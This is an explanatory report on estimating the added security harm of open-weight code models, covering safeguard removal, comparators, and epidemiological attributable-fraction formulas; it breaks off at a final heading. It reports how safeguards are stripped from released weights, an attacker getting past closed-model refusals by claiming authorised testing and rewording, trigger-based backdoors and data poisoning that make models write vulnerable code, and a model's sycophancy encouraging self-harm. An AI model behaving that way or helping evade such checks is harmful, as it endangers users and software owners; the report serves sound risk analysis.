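# Estimating the security harm that open-weight code models add

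## Open-weight code models and the ways they can harm security

A code model is any language model, including a general-purpose one, that people use to write, change or analyse software. Some code models only complete the line a programmer is typing. Others work as agents that read files, run commands and test their own changes with little supervision. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, the model is closed. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

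Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training software, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although people often call these models open source. Access ranges from systems that never leave a company to full publication of weights, data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line at the point where the weights become public, because the developer can then no longer update a filter, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down. Publishing the weights also has benefits, because it lets outside researchers examine the model, firms run it on data that must stay in-house, and defenders adapt it to their own networks.

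### Which safeguards survive release

Developers of closed models combine several safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse. They remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen prompts and answers with separate filters, monitor accounts, and ban customers who abuse the service. They can also withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

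Monitoring and bans depend on the provider's servers, so they stop working once the weights are released. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can run the model without it. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough effort will undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult.

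Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, because a user cannot restore an ability that the model never acquired. But it is also the safeguard least suited to code models. A model that can find and repair a vulnerability knows much of what an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate. Tse and colleagues note that filtering also does not stop a capable model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later.

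A less-guarded model is one whose safeguards are absent, weak or removable by its user. Such models are easy to find. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 with labels advertising that their safeguards were gone, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This count doesn't measure how many people use the models for attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats it as somewhat reassuring that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and focuses its concern on highly motivated attackers. But the need for skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one expert team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for everyone else to download.

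Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own results for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers who had ten tries with specially crafted inputs succeeded about half the time. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree, and much of it depends on whether anyone is in a position to notice the attempt.

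### From a coding mistake to a loss

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to steal information, alter it or put a system out of service. An exploit is the code or series of steps used to do this. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a security impact, so odd behaviour that gives an attacker nothing should not count as a vulnerability. The definitions in the *vulnerability* entry of the glossary published by NIST, the US standards institute, also cover weak procedures and internal controls.

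A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Its number lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and the software's maker often assigns that number. The catalogue covers only flaws that somebody found, judged to be real and published. A security advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability and usually gives the affected versions and the remedy.

An invented example shows how these terms connect. A programmer at a small firm asks a code model to write the customer-search page of a web-shop package that several thousand shops install. The page passes its tests and ships, but it puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, a flaw called SQL injection. Eight months later a researcher finds the vulnerability and reports it. The firm publishes a corrected version and an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE number. One shop postpones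 the update until after the holiday season. Meanwhile a criminal works out the flaw from the correction, writes an exploit and copies the shop's customer records. The shop pays for an investigation, letters to its customers and refunds on fraudulent orders.

The shop was caught in the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Attackers use this time to compare the old code with the new and infer the bug, according to Hive Security, a security site. The gap is often long. Abnormal AI, a security vendor, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report for a median of 43 days to fully repair vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. The delay can be longer for software that runs hospitals or power grids. According to an article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, a fix for a library called libIEC61850 was public for 76 days before the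 library had a versioned release, and equipment makers could not begin formally testing the fix until then.

### Three routes to harm

The route that this report calls accidental flaws begins with an honest mistake, as the web-shop case did. Code models learn from code written by people, including their mistakes. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that the training data is full of vulnerabilities and that models repeat types of error that have been common in software for decades. For example, *Broken by Default* (2026) finds that public code in the C programming language seldom checks that a size calculation has stayed within bounds before it reserves memory, and that models leave the check out too. Instructing models to write secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average and made no measurable difference on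 the memory tasks.

Explicit security instructions do not prevent all flaws. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models for secure production code and named the weaknesses to avoid. The models still produced detectable flaws 23% of the time, and 12.7% of the time the code was flawed but passed its functional tests. The study searched for harmless-looking prompts that tend to bring out flaws, so neither figure is an everyday rate. The paper calls its results a lower bound because it tested only Python, which rules out many memory errors, but the choice of prompts biases the figures upward.

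The second route is use by attackers, who can ask a code model to search for vulnerabilities, write exploits or malware, or compose fraudulent emails. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* compares ChatGPT with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT, but no provider can see an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on private machines.

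How much attackers gain is harder to say. Jason Baker of the consultancy GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in the wild were not very good, and that criminals' skill in using the models lagged behind their ambitions. But in May 2026 Google disclosed what Cyber Magazine's *In the AI Era, the Vulnerability Gap Is a Business Risk* describes as the first confirmed case of a criminal group using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a widely used administration tool, and it came to light before the group could launch its planned campaign. The case shows that criminals can use AI to build such exploits, but by itself it is not evidence about open-weight models, since closed models can also write exploits.

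The remaining route, planted flaws, needs a third party who wants other people's software to be weak. A developer could train a model to write vulnerable code under chosen conditions, or an outsider could slip tampered examples into its training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes the usual result, a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the request and then returns vulnerable code. In one test in *Poison with Style* (2026), a tampered model wrote vulnerable code in the great majority of cases with the trigger and only rarely without it, so ordinary testing could easily miss the defect.

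An attacker may need only a few hundred malicious documents to plant a backdoor in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean training data, while 100 were not. The backdoor was crude, making the model output gibberish when triggered, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against assuming that the same number would instil a complex behaviour in a far larger model. Closed models also learn from public data, so they share this exposure. Open-weight models have an additional one, because many people can modify and repost copies, and any of them can introduce a backdoor.

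Some harms are neither clearly accidental nor clearly deliberate. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of background detail. Without such detail, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change, while the absolute change is 8.2 percentage points. The company, which sells security products, used another language model to judge the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suspects a side effect of political training. Its researchers could bypass DeepSeek's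 own filters and test the bare model only because the weights were public, so openness also helps people discover this kind of problem.

### Why the routes must stay apart

Misuse safeguards respond to harmful requests, so a model with every safeguard in place will still answer a harmless request for a customer-search page, and its code may contain security flaws. Einstein and colleagues found flaws in the output of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that existing safety training does not adequately address them. The rate of accidental flaws seems to depend on the quality of the model. In CrowdStrike's comparison, newer models and models that reason before answering generally wrote safer code. Calling open-weight models "less guarded" is therefore mainly a claim about attacker use. Citing an open-weight model's flaw rate as proof that missing safeguards are dangerous confuses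 attacker use with accidental flaws.

Estimates of the harm from accidental flaws also have to account for baseline insecurity, the flaws and attacks that would exist without the release under study. Without the open-weight model, the programmer in the web-shop case would have written the page by hand or used another model, and might well have made the same mistake. The harm the release adds is the difference between the two outcomes, which can be negative if the model writes safer code than the programmer would have. For attackers, the baseline is what they could do with older tools, hired help and closed models. The ordinary rate of mistakes is a poor guide to the harm from planted flaws, because the person who plants a flaw knows where it is and can wait for a valuable target.

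The routes can overlap, as when an attacker uses one model to find flaws that another model introduced. The resulting loss has two contributing causes, so an analyst who adds separate totals for accidental flaws and attacker use will count it twice.

### The chain from flaw to loss

According to IEEE, the engineering association, a vulnerability does harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US cyber defence agency CISA, defines an attack as an attempt, but NIST's entry for *intrusion* also includes failed attempts. So here *attack* means an attempt, and *successful intrusion* means one in which the attacker gets in.

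| Link | What researchers can count | What can stop harm before the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw or capability | Flawed programs among those a model writes; test attacks a model completes | A reviewer catches the flaw, the software is out of reach, or no attacker takes an interest |
| Attack | Attempts that defenders record | The target has installed the fix, or another defence holds |
| Successful intrusion | Break-ins that victims notice and report | Defenders remove the intruder in time |
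| Loss | Money, stolen records, hours of outage | End of the chain |

Most studies measure the top row, because a laboratory can run thousands of coding tasks or simulated attacks in a few days, but policymakers care about the bottom row. A simple way to connect the two is to multiply the number of flaws by the chance that a flaw draws an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the average loss. If the later terms held steady, 10% more flaws would mean 10% more loss, but they seldom do. Extra flaws may add almost no loss when attackers already know of more open flaws than they have time to use. Losses can also climb while the number of flaws stays the same, if a model makes exploits easy to write.

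Open weights make the chain harder to follow because nobody has a complete record of who runs the model or for what. Partly for this reason, a quiet period after a release is weak evidence of safety, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as proof of it. A wave of attacks after a release doesn't prove that the release caused harm either, because software was already insecure and attackers had other tools. Estimating the added harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the release, which nobody observed.

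## Choosing the comparison that defines added harm

Marginal harm is expected harm with a release minus expected harm under a comparator, a stated alternative in which the release did not happen or happened differently:

marginal harm = E(H | release) − E(H | comparator)

Here H is the harm over a fixed period, such as a year's losses from intrusions, and E is the average of H over the period's possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

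An estimate of added harm has no meaning until the analyst names the comparator. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still report figures that differ tenfold, because one subtracts the harm expected without AI and the other subtracts the harm expected when many open-weight models are already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers measure risk against a mixture of baselines, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems, and if so, whose. *Risk thresholds* also advises stating the increase as an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

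### One intruder and six comparators

Suppose an intruder of modest skill breaks into small firms and demands money for their data. When a new open-weight code model comes out, he downloads a copy without safeguards, and over the next year he causes an expected loss of $500,000. The dollar figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Comparator | His expected loss under the comparator | Marginal harm of the release |
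|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Guarded closed models only | $380,000 | $120,000 |
| Open-weight models already available | $440,000 | $60,000 |
| The same weights, released six months later | $470,000 | $30,000 |
| The same model, trained without dangerous material | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| A rival releases an equivalent model anyway | $500,000 | $0 |

Without any AI, the intruder would still have scanning tools, stolen passwords and advice from criminal forums. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this baseline, which it defines as a situation with no significant use of AI. One advantage of this baseline is that some historical data exist for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it largely from how often similar events happened in the past. But the $300,000 is the extra loss the intruder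 causes with AI in general, and he would have caused most of it without this release.

Guarded closed models can also help an attacker a good deal. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, recounts a report by OALABS Research on a man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Many of his prompts were vague and unskilled, and he told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions the models flagged ten policy violations in total, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Assuming that guarded models give an attacker no help would therefore overstate what open weights add. But the case doesn't show how often safeguards work, because attackers who gave up or lost their accounts rarely leave such a record.

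If the intruder already has last year's open-weight model, the new one adds only the difference between them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that studies of how much a model helps people usually compare it with internet search. It suggests that other available language models may be a more useful comparison for deciding whether to release a particular model.

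A six-month delay would leave him with the older model for half the year ($220,000) and the new one for the other half ($250,000), for a total of $470,000. Delay prevents more harm if defenders use early access to fix flaws. If their fixes cut his second-half total to $200,000, the comparator would fall to $420,000, and the marginal harm of releasing at once would rise from $30,000 to $80,000. Z.AI took a similar approach with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

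Even if removing dangerous material from the training data works perfectly, the intruder would use the older open-weight model for break-ins and the filtered one for ordinary programming. The expected loss he causes therefore could not fall much below the $440,000 he causes with the older model alone.

The last row of the table is the most contentious. Rivals do release similar models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released after judging it no more dangerous than existing models. They add that neither company presented a comparable evaluation. But forecasts of a rival release are rarely certain. If the chance of one is 70%, the comparator is 0.7 × $500,000 + 0.3 × $440,000 = $482,000, and the marginal harm is $18,000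 instead of zero.

Even if a rival is certain to release its model, the added harm may be above zero. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that any of these conditions holds, especially the last. An attacker may have heard only of the best-known model or lack the hardware for the rival's, and two models with different strengths can help an attacker more than either does alone.

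For accidental flaws, the comparison is with how programmers would otherwise have written the same software. Williams and colleagues expect harm from accidents to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second flawed model can add harm even if an equally flawed one is already available. It adds harm only to the extent that it attracts people who would otherwise have written safer code or not written the software at all.

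### Separating a stronger model from weaker guarding

A new open-weight release often combines greater capability than earlier models with removable safeguards. A two-by-two table of capability and safeguard removability separates their effects. Each cell gives the expected loss an intruder would cause if he could get only models of that kind.

| | Safeguards kept | Safeguards lost |
|---|---|---|
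| Old capability | $340,000 | $440,000 |
| New capability | $380,000 | $500,000 |

Replacing the old model with the stronger new one adds $40,000 in harm if safeguards stay in place and $60,000 if they are gone. Losing the safeguards adds $100,000 with the old model and $120,000 with the new one. Someone who compares the new model without safeguards to the old model with them will find a difference of $160,000, and may attribute all of it to open weights, although part of it comes from the new model being more capable.

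Each of the two effects is $20,000 larger when the other change has already happened, so that amount belongs to the combination. There is some reason to expect such an interaction in reality, because Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a guarded model and a stripped copy widens as models get larger. That evidence comes from capability tests, so it is of little use for estimating the dollar losses the gap produces.

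The table also shows that a developer today can prevent less harm by withholding a new model's weights than the gap between open and closed models suggests. Old models without safeguards are already in circulation, and nobody can withdraw them. If the developer kept the new model behind a guarded service, the intruder would still use the old unguarded one and cause at least $440,000 of loss. Keeping the weights private would therefore prevent at most $60,000 of loss, even though the loss would be $120,000 lower in a world with only guarded models.

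### The six-step framework of 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish marginal risk as the standard for debates about open weights. The paper defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or existing technology such as web search. Its six-step method is adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and the paper tries it on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws.

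| Step | What the analyst must establish | Their answer for automated vulnerability detection, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | Individual hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | How much risk there is without open models | An attacker needs one flaw while defenders must cover them all; skilled attackers already use automated tools |
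| Existing defences | How society already limits the harm | Layered defences, defenders' own scans, and bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders could respond to the addition | Models can improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
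| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the conclusion | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence does not shift sharply |

The existing tools include fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. In comparing open models with closed ones, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a provider that monitors its users may still be unable to tell which of them are attackers, because looking for vulnerabilities is often legitimate work. The Ethiopian case later bore this out. Kapoor and colleagues also gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 code from a recently published vulnerability, and both models spotted the mistake, a copy operation that could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. This single example illustrates that the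 models had some ability in common but doesn't measure how far apart they were.

They concluded from these steps that the marginal risk of open models for vulnerability detection was low. This conclusion did not extend to other cyber threats such as malware creation, which they said needs its own analysis, and they complained that researchers often lump such threats together. By contrast, they judged the marginal risk considerable for nonconsensual sexual images, where open models were already doing visible damage.

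Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The cybersecurity study, which Seger and others published in 2023, described AI-written malware in broad terms but identified no clear attackers. It did not say how common malware attacks already were, and it mentioned defences such as bug bounties without examining how much they help. It also gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident, and did not compare them with internet searches or with closed models whose safeguards a user had bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues say these gaps don't make the study wrong, but it could not establish on its own that open models had raised the risk.

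The framework has limits that its designers acknowledge. It provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, or to assess dangers that nobody has yet thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so anyone studying accidental flaws has to adapt it.

The verdict of February 2024 is out of date. By June 2026, Uren was describing open-weight models as extremely useful for a range of offensive tasks. He cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, performed competitively with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren thinks the Ethiopian hacker could now get the same degree of automation from Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own machine, though this is his informed judgement rather than a test result. He did not think at the time that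 attackers could simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign.

Comparative evidence has improved less than the models have. Casper and colleagues still say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add relative to closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### How governments and developers have used the idea

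The NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adopted marginal risk in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class. The risk also had to be greater than that from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models, and it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already public. Because a risk must meet all three conditions, the strictest comparison determines the result. For the imagined intruder, that would be the comparison with existing open-weight models, which gave $60,000.

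The agency recognized that the evidence its test requires to justify a restriction might arrive too late to prevent a model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter called the marginal risk from cyberattacks unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other deception, and noted that attackers with fewer resources had been gaining access to better tools for years. Its *Policy Approaches* chapter recommended against restricting open weights at that time, and advised the government to monitor the field and keep the option of restricting some models later.

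AI companies use similar comparisons to decide which dangers their safety policies should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes such policies as most valuable where a model does more than replace existing tools that are similarly effective. Some companies also make their safeguards depend on their rivals'. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

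The 2026 framework from Tse and colleagues deals specifically with open weights. It was produced by Concordia AI, a consultancy, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in where the limits are set. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each model with existing tools and closed models, and treat the added risk as minimal if the model only provides what is already cheap and accessible. They recommend testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights, rather than the version the developer releases. Because nobody can monitor or withdraw copies of the weights, they also want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

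How much scrutiny a model gets depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them requires the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, however, open-weight models can become steadily more dangerous and still count as well below the frontier. The framework partly guards against this with "red lines", which are specified unacceptable outcomes that lead the developer to suspend a release.

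### When small steps add up

Developers that compare each release only with the previous one can approve a large rise in harm through a series of small increases. Suppose a rule allows each release to increase expected harm by up to 5%. Ten releases that comply can raise it by up to 63%, and twenty by up to 165%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls comparison with previous open-weight releases a "slippery slope".

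The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers can shrink each increase without slowing down by taking smaller steps more often. It also notes that increases add up across developers, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post raises the idea of limiting the rate of increase instead of the size of each step, which its author had not seen anyone propose.

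The arithmetic helps to locate the fault. Let H₀ be the expected harm before a series of releases, H₁ the harm after the first release, and Hₙ the harm after the last. Then

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀

So adding up the comparisons with each previous release gives the whole rise in harm. The danger is that nobody adds them up, because each decision concerns a single step. Comparisons with a rival's release, however, do leave out harm. If two developers publish equivalent models in the same month and each treats the other's release as inevitable, both report a marginal harm of zero, although together they have added the intruder's $60,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly in part because they expect their competitors to do so. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five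 asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all the operators liable.

Other industries also compare new systems with old ones, but on stricter terms. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this rule permits no increase in danger, small increases cannot accumulate.

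One remedy is a fixed reference date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the baseline moves as models are released, each model can look safe while total harm becomes unacceptable. The paper therefore recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total harm before it reaches that point. The other remedy is an absolute limit on total expected harm, which stays the same however many models are released.

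The reply is that a fixed reference ignores what attackers can already get. Suppose a developer publishes a small model that is weaker than the one an intruder already uses. Compared with what was available in 2023, the new model would appear to give him a large advantage, but withholding it would not reduce the number of victims. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. An absolute limit on risk has the same problem, because once older models have reached the limit, the next release would exceed it however little it added. Williams and colleagues note that total risk is also harder to measure than a difference in risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

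The objection and the reply apply to different decisions. A developer considering one release needs to know what withholding it would change, so the developer should compare the model with what attackers can already get. A government considering a rule for all future releases, or a budget for defence, needs to know how much harm has risen since a fixed date, because its decision affects the whole series of releases. An estimate of marginal harm should therefore include both comparisons, list the models in the moving baseline, and give the date of the fixed one. Using only the moving baseline can leave a real increase in harm out of every developer's estimate.

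### Gross harm and net harm

So far the calculation has counted only what the intruder gains. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, so a release may also prevent losses. Gross harm is the additional loss from attacks and flaws that the model makes possible. Net harm subtracts the losses that defenders avoid by using it:

net harm = gross harm − losses prevented

If the new model adds $60,000 to the damage the intruder is expected to cause but helps his likely targets avoid $80,000 of other losses, gross harm is $60,000 and net harm is −$20,000. Harm and benefit must be measured against the same comparator. Defenders also have closed models, so the benefit of open weights includes only the losses they could not have avoided with those models.

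That benefit can still be substantial where defenders need to adapt a model or keep their data private. The NTIA cites Security-BERT, a cyber-threat detection tool built on an open model. The agency also cautions that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house, which reduces what the public release adds. A closed model that cannot distinguish a criminal from a security tester may also refuse some legitimate testers, who would then gain more from an open-weight alternative.

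Attackers benefit sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new ability the day he acquires it, but a flaw that a defender finds stays open until the fix reaches users. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open-weight models improve and faster than attackers gain access to them. Net harm may therefore be positive in the first months after a release and negative later, so an estimate has to state the period it covers.

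Some groups can also be worse off even when the total effect is favourable. Large firms with security staff are best placed to use a code model to protect themselves, while a small shop that postpones its updates faces a better-equipped intruder and gets little benefit.

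## Attributable-risk measures from epidemiology

An analyst can express marginal harm as a share of the total instead of an amount. Measured against the open-weight models already available, the release accounts for $60,000 of the imagined intruder's $500,000 expected loss, or 12%. Epidemiologists call the share of cases ascribed to an exposure the attributable fraction. They have calculated such shares since 1953, when Morton Levin introduced one to measure the effect of smoking on lung cancer. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* defines the attributable fraction for a whole population as the observed frequency of cases minus the frequency that would occur if nobody were exposed, divided by the observed frequency.

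In medicine, a case is usually a person who falls ill. For software, a case can be a vulnerable component, such as a function or a file, or a successful intrusion. The exposure is use of the model under study by the developer who writes the component or the attacker who breaks in. The software figures that follow are illustrative.

### From relative risk to a share of all cases

Risk is the share of a group that become cases in a given period. Relative risk (RR) is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. If 13% of the components developers write with a model are vulnerable, compared with 10% of those they write by hand, the relative risk is 1.3.

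| Symbol | General meaning | For accidental flaws | For attacker use |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Risk without the exposure | Share of hand-written components that are vulnerable | Intrusions per year by an attacker without the model |
| RR | Risk with the exposure divided by r₀ | Flaw rate with the model divided by flaw rate by hand | Intrusions per attacker with the model divided by intrusions per attacker without it |
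| p | Exposed share of the population | Share of all components that developers write with the model | Share of attackers who use the model |
| p_c | Exposed share of the cases | Share of vulnerable components that developers wrote with the model | Share of intrusions in which the attacker used the model |

Suppose a share p of the population is exposed. The unexposed have risk r₀ and the exposed have risk RR × r₀, so the risk across the whole population is

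(1 − p) × r₀ + p × RR × r₀ = r₀ × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure the risk would be r₀, so the exposure adds r₀ × p(RR − 1). Dividing the addition by the total cancels r₀ and gives Levin's formula:

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If developers write 10% of components with the model and the relative risk is 1.3, the attributable fraction is 0.03/1.03, or 2.9%. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, points out that the attributable fraction can be low even when the relative risk is high, if few people are exposed. For the same reason, a fraction calculated for one population seldom applies to another, although the relative risk may.

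The other common version, which many epidemiologists call Miettinen's formula, starts from the cases. Without the exposure, the risk in the exposed group would have been 1/RR of what it was. So a share 1 − 1/RR of the exposed cases, which equals (RR − 1)/RR, would not have occurred. Multiplying by the exposed share of all cases gives

population attributable fraction = p_c(RR − 1) / RR

In the same example, 12.6% of vulnerable components come from the model, and 0.126 × 0.3/1.3 is again 2.9%.

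### Why the two formulas can disagree

The formulas agree only if the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same risk without the exposure. Often their risks would have differed anyway, because a confounder affects both who is exposed and who becomes a case. For example, developers might use a model mostly for code that reads data from strangers, and such code is more likely to be vulnerable whoever writes it.

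| Kind of component | Written by hand | Of these, vulnerable | Written with the model | Of these, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside data | 100 | 10 | 100 | 15 |
| Internal tool | 700 | 14 | 100 | 3 |
| Total | 800 | 24 | 200 | 18 |

The model raises the flaw rate by half for each kind of component, so the relative risk adjusted for kind of component is 1.5. The crude relative risk, without that adjustment, is 9% divided by 3%, or 3.0. If developers had written everything by hand, 36 components would have been vulnerable instead of 42, so the true attributable fraction is 6/42, or 14.3%.

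The case-based formula with the adjusted relative risk gives the right answer, 18/42 × 0.5/1.5 = 14.3%. Levin's formula with the same relative risk gives only 9.1%. With the crude relative risk, both formulas give 28.6%, because that figure also attributes to the model the risk of the work developers gave it.

Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) explain the failure in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*. Levin's formula applies the relative increase to the average baseline risk, which here is 3.6%. But the components that developers wrote with the model had a baseline risk of 6%, so a 50% increase produced more flaws than the formula predicts. The case-based formula avoids the error because p_c already reflects the riskier work. It starts from the flaws that occurred in model-written code and calculates the share that the model added.

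If the relative risk differs between kinds of code, the case-based formula requires the relative risk for the code that people write with the model. In a medical example from Ferguson and colleagues, the true fraction was 38.5%. The case-based formula gave 34.6% using the relative risk for the whole population, and Levin's formula gave 31%.

Ferguson and colleagues also show that the relative error in Levin's formula grows as the exposure becomes rarer. This matters for a single open-weight model, which may account for a small share of all code. Researchers still use Levin's formula widely, including in the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the causes of illness by country, because p is easier to find in published work than p_c. Software researchers may be tempted to do the same, because they can survey developers about how often they use a model, but to find p_c they must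 establish how each vulnerable component came about. If a study reports both the crude and adjusted relative risks, researchers can use the crude one to calculate p_c as p × RR/[1 + p(RR − 1)]. With p = 0.2 and a crude RR of 3, p_c is 0.2 × 3/1.4, or 42.9%. They can then use this p_c with the adjusted relative risk in the case-based formula.

Investigators who trace individual cases may not have a relative risk. *Tuberculosis Transmission Attributable to Close Contacts and HIV Status, Malawi* therefore replaced (RR − 1)/RR with the share of known contacts for which the researchers had confirmed transmission. An analyst could similarly use the share of suspected model-written vulnerabilities that tracing confirms. But tracing a faulty line to a model doesn't show that the programmer would have avoided the same mistake without it, so this method may overstate what the model added.

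Finding an exposure in a case is weak evidence that the exposure caused it. *Addressing the Analytic Challenges of Cross-Sectional Pediatric Pneumonia Etiology Data* reports a virus in 8.2% of pneumonia cases and 4.3% of the comparison group. From these figures, it attributes about half of the infected cases, or 4% of all cases, to the virus. Model-written code would likewise appear in vulnerable components even if the model had no effect on security, because such code is widespread.

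### Moving users to another tool

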